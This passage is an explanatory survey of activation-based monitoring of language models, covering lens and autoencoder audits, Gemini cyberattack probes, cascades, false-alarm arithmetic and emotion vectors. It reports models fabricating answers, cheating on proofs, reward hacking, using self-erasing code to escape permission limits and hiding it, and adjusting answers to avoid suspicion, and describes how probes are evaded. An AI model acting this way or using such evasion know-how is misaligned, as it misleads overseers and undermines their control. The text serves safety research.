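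The correct answers came from an earlier study that used NLAs, so the test favors the NLA. That also makes it hard to tell whether the J-lens missed something in the Russian example or the NLA made it up. All three auditors had a readout tool as well as the transcript, so the scores don't measure how much any tool added to careful reading.

*How to Train Your Model Organism* includes that comparison on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues trained 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with a bias. Some favored a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose low doses for Asian patients. An auditing model saw ten biased answers and could question the model that gave them. In some conditions it could also use J-lens readouts, SAE features relabeled with clinical text, or steering along an honesty direction. A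 judge then rated the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5.

All three tools helped with the racial bias. For the age bias, honesty steering lowered the score by 0.21 points. Each tool's benefit varied so much between biases that the study does not support a general ranking of J-lens readouts and SAE features. Plain questioning often worked too. The auditor succeeded more often when the organism mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (rank correlation 0.79).

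Results from this suite partly answer the objection about readable traces. When Wang and colleagues applied Minder and colleagues' test to the models trained without added chat data, they found almost no trace of the biases in activations on unrelated text. The J-lens could still reveal a bias in some of them. On one question about an Asian patient, it showed "minimal" and "minimizing" in a model that had kept most of its medical knowledge. In a more damaged model with the same bias, it showed only the patient's ethnicity, and an auditor could not have guessed the effect on dosage from that.

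### Suggesting explanations and confirming them

Anthropic invited a public review of the Jacobian lens. The reviewer considers the lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less so for confirming them, and recommends using it early in an investigation and treating a striking word as some evidence but not proof. The reviewer rates the lens as comparable to SAEs, which probably capture more of the important concepts but also more unimportant ones. The reviewer also asks for data on how often the lens gives false positives.

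In one of Gurnee and colleagues' case studies, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for news about interpretability research, and an auditor returned invented results saying that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. Claude left these results out of its answer and reported made-up progress instead. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" inside the search results, so Claude had apparently taken them for a prompt injection, an attempt to plant instructions in its input. From the transcript alone, the reviewer would have seen a plain fabrication and not thought of this explanation. They can now test it in other ways, for example by changing the search results.

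The test on the reward-hacking model impressed the reviewer less, because broad misalignment of that kind is probably easy to detect by other means. If the lens indicated during an evaluation that the model had recognized the test, the reviewer would be moderately more confident that it had.

A small test on Qwen2.5-7B supports this cautious view. The model sometimes followed a hint without saying so. The lens detected these hidden hints with an AUROC of 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a classifier based only on word frequencies in the transcript. The difference was too small to meet one of the success criteria the experimenter had set in advance. On control prompts without hints, the lens scored 0.591, which the experimenter counted as chance.

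## Monitoring in deployed systems

A detector that does well in a controlled test can still be useless on live traffic, where almost every exchange is harmless. Test sets tend to hide this problem because researchers include a far higher proportion of harmful cases than ordinary users send.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 90% of harmful exchanges with a 1% false positive rate. A million exchanges then include 100 harmful ones, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so a person who checked every alert would find harm in fewer than one in 100.

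Reducing false alarms to one per true alarm would require a false positive rate of about 0.009%. But if scores are Gaussian with the same spread for harmful and harmless exchanges, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 catches 72% of harmful exchanges at a 1% false positive rate and only 20% at 0.009%. Confirming a rate that low would also require about 33,000 harmless exchanges without a false alarm, by the same calculation that gave Gao's figure of 59 cases for a 5% rate.

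The acceptable false alarm rate depends on what an alert does. Every false alarm affects a user if alerts block the answer, but a 1% rate may be fine if they only trigger a closer check by another model.

The threshold may also stop working as traffic changes. For example, the assistant-direction threshold set on English text would have interfered with ordinary answers in 30 other languages. A monitor meant to stop a harmful answer has to finish before the user sees the answer. Whoever reviews an alert needs something to check, but a probe gives only a score, with no explanation.

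### Google DeepMind's probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In the experiments, the probes read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while the model processed the user's input. Google DeepMind used the findings to deploy probes on user-facing versions of Gemini.

The biggest difficulty was long prompts, which can reach about a million tokens when a user pastes in whole code repositories. An ordinary linear probe scores each token and averages the scores. If 100 tokens of an attack are among 900,000 tokens of harmless code, they make up only about 1/9,000 of the average, so even very high scores on them hardly change the result.

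Taking the highest score instead of the average makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would set off the monitor 59% of the time.

Kramár and colleagues tried both approaches. Their second linear probe, a design from Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, takes the highest value of a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens. The probe they selected for further tests passes each activation through a small neural network, then computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. For comparison, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash read and judge each prompt.

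| | Linear probe, average | Linear probe, highest running average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | |
| Short coding prompts | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 13.55% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless conversations about security | 8.20% | 75.41% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.69% | 11.37% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
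| Very long prompts | 99.13% | 1.73% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.56% | 14.15% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

Both linear probes use directions trained in the same way. Changing only how the monitor combines token scores cut missed attacks in long prompts from 99% to 2%, but raised false alarms on harmless security conversations from 8% to 75%. Much of a monitor's performance can therefore depend on choices other than the direction. The selected probe avoids both extremes, but it is not a single direction.

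The selected probe was trained only on short prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts had a slightly lower overall error, but training it took 22 times as much compute.

Kramár and colleagues chose a threshold by minimizing a weighted error on a validation set. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. They deliberately used different kinds of prompts in the validation and test sets, so the test partly measures how well a threshold works when traffic changes.

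Even so, if one prompt in 10,000 were an attack and all prompts were short, the selected probe would raise about 77 false alarms for each attack it caught, and Gemini 2.5 Flash would raise about 33. When another Gemini model rewrote each attack once as a story, 42% of the attacks got past the selected probe, which suggests that determined attackers could evade it. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

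### Sending doubtful cases to a second monitor

In a cascade, the system lets through prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to a language model that reads the text. When Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted error was lower than for either monitor alone. A cheaper setting still had a lower error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide, so the size of the improvement in error is uncertain.

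The second monitor's usefulness depends on which alerts it receives. Suppose Flash checked every alert in the example with 111 false alarms per true one. It would confirm about 82 of the 90 true alerts. If the 9,999 false alarms resembled ordinary coding prompts, Flash would wrongly confirm about 30 of them, leaving nearly three true alerts for every false one. If they resembled short, harmless questions about security, where Flash's false positive rate is 14%, it would wrongly confirm about 1,400, or 17 for each true alert. The less favorable figure is probably more realistic, because a cyberattack probe's false alarms would mostly come from prompts that look like cyberattacks.

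OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal traffic. Activation probes form "Layer 0". In the later layers, a model reviews cases, an agent investigates them, and a further automated investigation follows. People handle the response. The system is meant to catch unauthorized actions by the company's own agents rather than harmful requests from users.

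Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

### Three kinds of reading in one system card

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The model's *System Card* (2026) includes a long section on its activations. Anthropic's researchers used emotion vectors, SAE features and a model that describes activations in text, mostly to investigate particular incidents after they had happened.

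Emotion vectors are data-derived directions, made in much the same way as persona vectors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and researchers contrasted the activations those stories produced. The vectors also respond to situations not described in emotional terms. Anthropic tested prompts in which a user reported taking larger and larger doses of a drug. As the dose approached a lethal level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

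*White-Box Interpretability*, part of an independent online summary of the card, reports that the SAE came from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The SAE's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "rootkit/backdoor". Another page of the summary, *Section 4b*, describes the closest thing in the card to routine monitoring. An automated pipeline chose features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress, then periodically checked samples of transcripts from the model's training. Such a pipeline can be slower and raise more false alarms than a monitor on user traffic and still be useful, because researchers only need it to decide where to look.

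Anthropic published the card in April 2026, three months before Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens. The directions in the card, like those in Google's probes, are all data-derived.

### Could a monitor for emotions miss dangerous behavior?

Peiris (2026), a cosmologist at the University of Cambridge, raises this possibility in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, using only published results. The paper starts from two findings in the system card that are hard to reconcile. When the model kept failing at a task, its "desperation" vector rose before it cheated. But when the model was working as an agent, steering toward positive emotions increased destructive actions, and steering toward negative emotions reduced them. A monitor that treated negative emotion as the warning sign would therefore be misleading in some cases.

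Timing is also a problem, because desperation fell once the model found a way forward, even by cheating. In one case, when Claude tried to prove something unprovable, desperation rose during its honest attempts and dropped when it settled on a trivial trick. Desperation rose again briefly when Claude doubted the trick, and then "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as Claude presented an incorrect proof. An alarm based on desperation might have given early warning, but it would have stopped by the time Claude gave the wrong answer.

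Peiris offers two explanations. In one, the vectors represent something that works like an emotion and drives the behavior. In the other, the model represents its situation, such as being an agent running out of options. Since people describe such situations in emotional language, the emotion vectors would pick up part of that representation and miss the rest.

The difference matters most when a model hides wrongdoing without anything like distress. The card documents two such incidents. In one, the model used self-erasing code to get around a restriction on its permissions. In the other, it had seen the correct answer to a problem and widened its confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic reported SAE features and text descriptions for both incidents but no emotion readings. In the permissions incident, the text descriptions mentioned "escalating excitement" while the model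 built its workaround, but contained only strategic terms once it began hiding what it had done.

The obvious test is to run the emotion vectors on these incidents. If they stay flat while the concealment features are active, a monitor that relied on the emotion vectors would have missed the cover-up. Anthropic may already have run this test without publishing the result. Outsiders can't run the test because they have no access to the model's activations.

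The card reports one relevant measurement, a cosine of only about 0.13 between a feature for unsafe code and each of the ten emotion vectors closest to it. If that feature added 100 units to an activation, each of those emotion readings would change by about 13, which other changes in the activation could easily hide. Peiris suggests making the same measurement for the concealment features. A low cosine wouldn't be conclusive, though, because a model that is hiding something may also represent fear or guilt along other directions.

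Peiris favors the situational explanation, partly because steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 toward desperation made it cheat more without sounding desperate. This is limited evidence that desperation isn't the cause, since a representation can affect what a model does without affecting its tone. Stronger evidence is that "paranoia" and "perfectionist" vectors both made the model more cautious, although only paranoia is an emotion.

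Monitoring with emotion vectors could miss some misbehavior whichever explanation is right. Even if functional emotions drive some misbehavior, they may not accompany all of it. The published results give no reason to rely on these vectors to detect concealment, though they don't show that the vectors would miss it.

### Translating activations into text

The natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) from the detection experiments produce sentences instead of scores or lists of words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build an NLA from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a description, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original.

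A person can check a sentence such as "the user is probably Russian" against the transcript much more easily than a score of 2.7. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions. The two copies could come to use a phrase that helps rebuild the activation but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they used other methods to confirm the findings from their audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

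Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3), writes that tools for translating activations into text are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. It has moved from trying to explain a network's mechanisms completely, which proved difficult, to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months.

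Newer models reveal less in their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, monitors that read only text will miss more, and activation monitors will matter more even if they remain imperfect. But activation readings may become less reliable if a developer trains a model against them.

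### What each reading costs

The cost of a reading ranges from almost nothing to many times the cost of running the model. Take a model with 80 layers, 8,192 dimensions and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Processing one token takes about 24 × 80 × 8,192² ≈ 129 billion arithmetic operations. Reading one layer at that token would add roughly the following:

| Reading | Operations | Share of the model's own work |
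|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (one dot product) | 16 thousand | 0.00001% |
| Jacobian lens, list of 1,000 words | 16 million | 0.01% |
| SAE with 65,536 features | 1.1 billion | 0.8% |
| Jacobian lens, full vocabulary | 2.2 billion | 1.7% |
| Text description of 100 tokens | 13 trillion | 10,000% |

The SAE figure covers only the encoder and grows with the size of the dictionary. With a million features, it would be about 13%. The figure in the last row is for a description written by a full-sized copy of the model. A company could use that much compute to describe a few selected activations, but not every token in its traffic.

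The full lens needs relatively more computation in a small model, where the vocabulary is large relative to the rest of the model. A research engineer calculated that in GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, reading the full vocabulary at one layer takes about 17% as much computation as running the model. Reading it at all 24 layers takes about four times as much as running the model, while reading a list of 1,000 words at five layers takes under 2% as much.

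The engineer also timed the lens on a GPU. Shrinking the list to 100 words should have cut the overhead to 0.17%, but the measured slowdown stayed at about 1.2%, because starting extra computation on the GPU takes a fixed amount of time. Full-vocabulary readouts slowed the model less than expected from the operation counts. The engineer tested one conversation at a time, which probably left the GPU with spare capacity that a busy server wouldn't have.

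A monitor with a short list of words needs only one dot product per word, and it should use these raw values. A softmax over only the listed words makes their probabilities add up to 1 even when none of them is relevant. If the list contained violent words, for example, a question about the weather in London would still give one of them a high probability.

Better lenses need not require more compute to run. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that the J++-lens recovers intermediate concepts more reliably than the original lens, and it still reduces to a single matrix per layer.

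A short list can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to include. A cascade could partly make up for this by running probes or a word list, which take less compute, on everything and the full lens only on what they flag. But the full lens would then never run on a case that the first monitors had missed.

### What outsiders can check

Kramár and colleagues report error rates for each type of prompt, which is more detail than most descriptions of deployed monitors include. But these rates come from test sets, so they don't show how often Gemini's users attempt attacks, how many live alerts correspond to real attacks, or how many attacks the deployed probes miss.

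Companies themselves may not know how many cases their monitors miss. In the example with one harmful exchange in 10,000, a monitor with 90% detection misses ten harmful exchanges in every million. An auditor sampling unflagged exchanges at random would have to read about 99,000 to find one of them. OpenAI lists audits of internal traffic among its checks, along with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming. Estimating misses with simulated attacks takes much less work, but it covers only the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

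For the evaluation group METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the internal version of Anthropic's risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities and less on safeguards such as monitoring. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

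That review was limited because the reviewers worked only from the report and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes many monitoring techniques as new, and their effectiveness and limits as still poorly understood.
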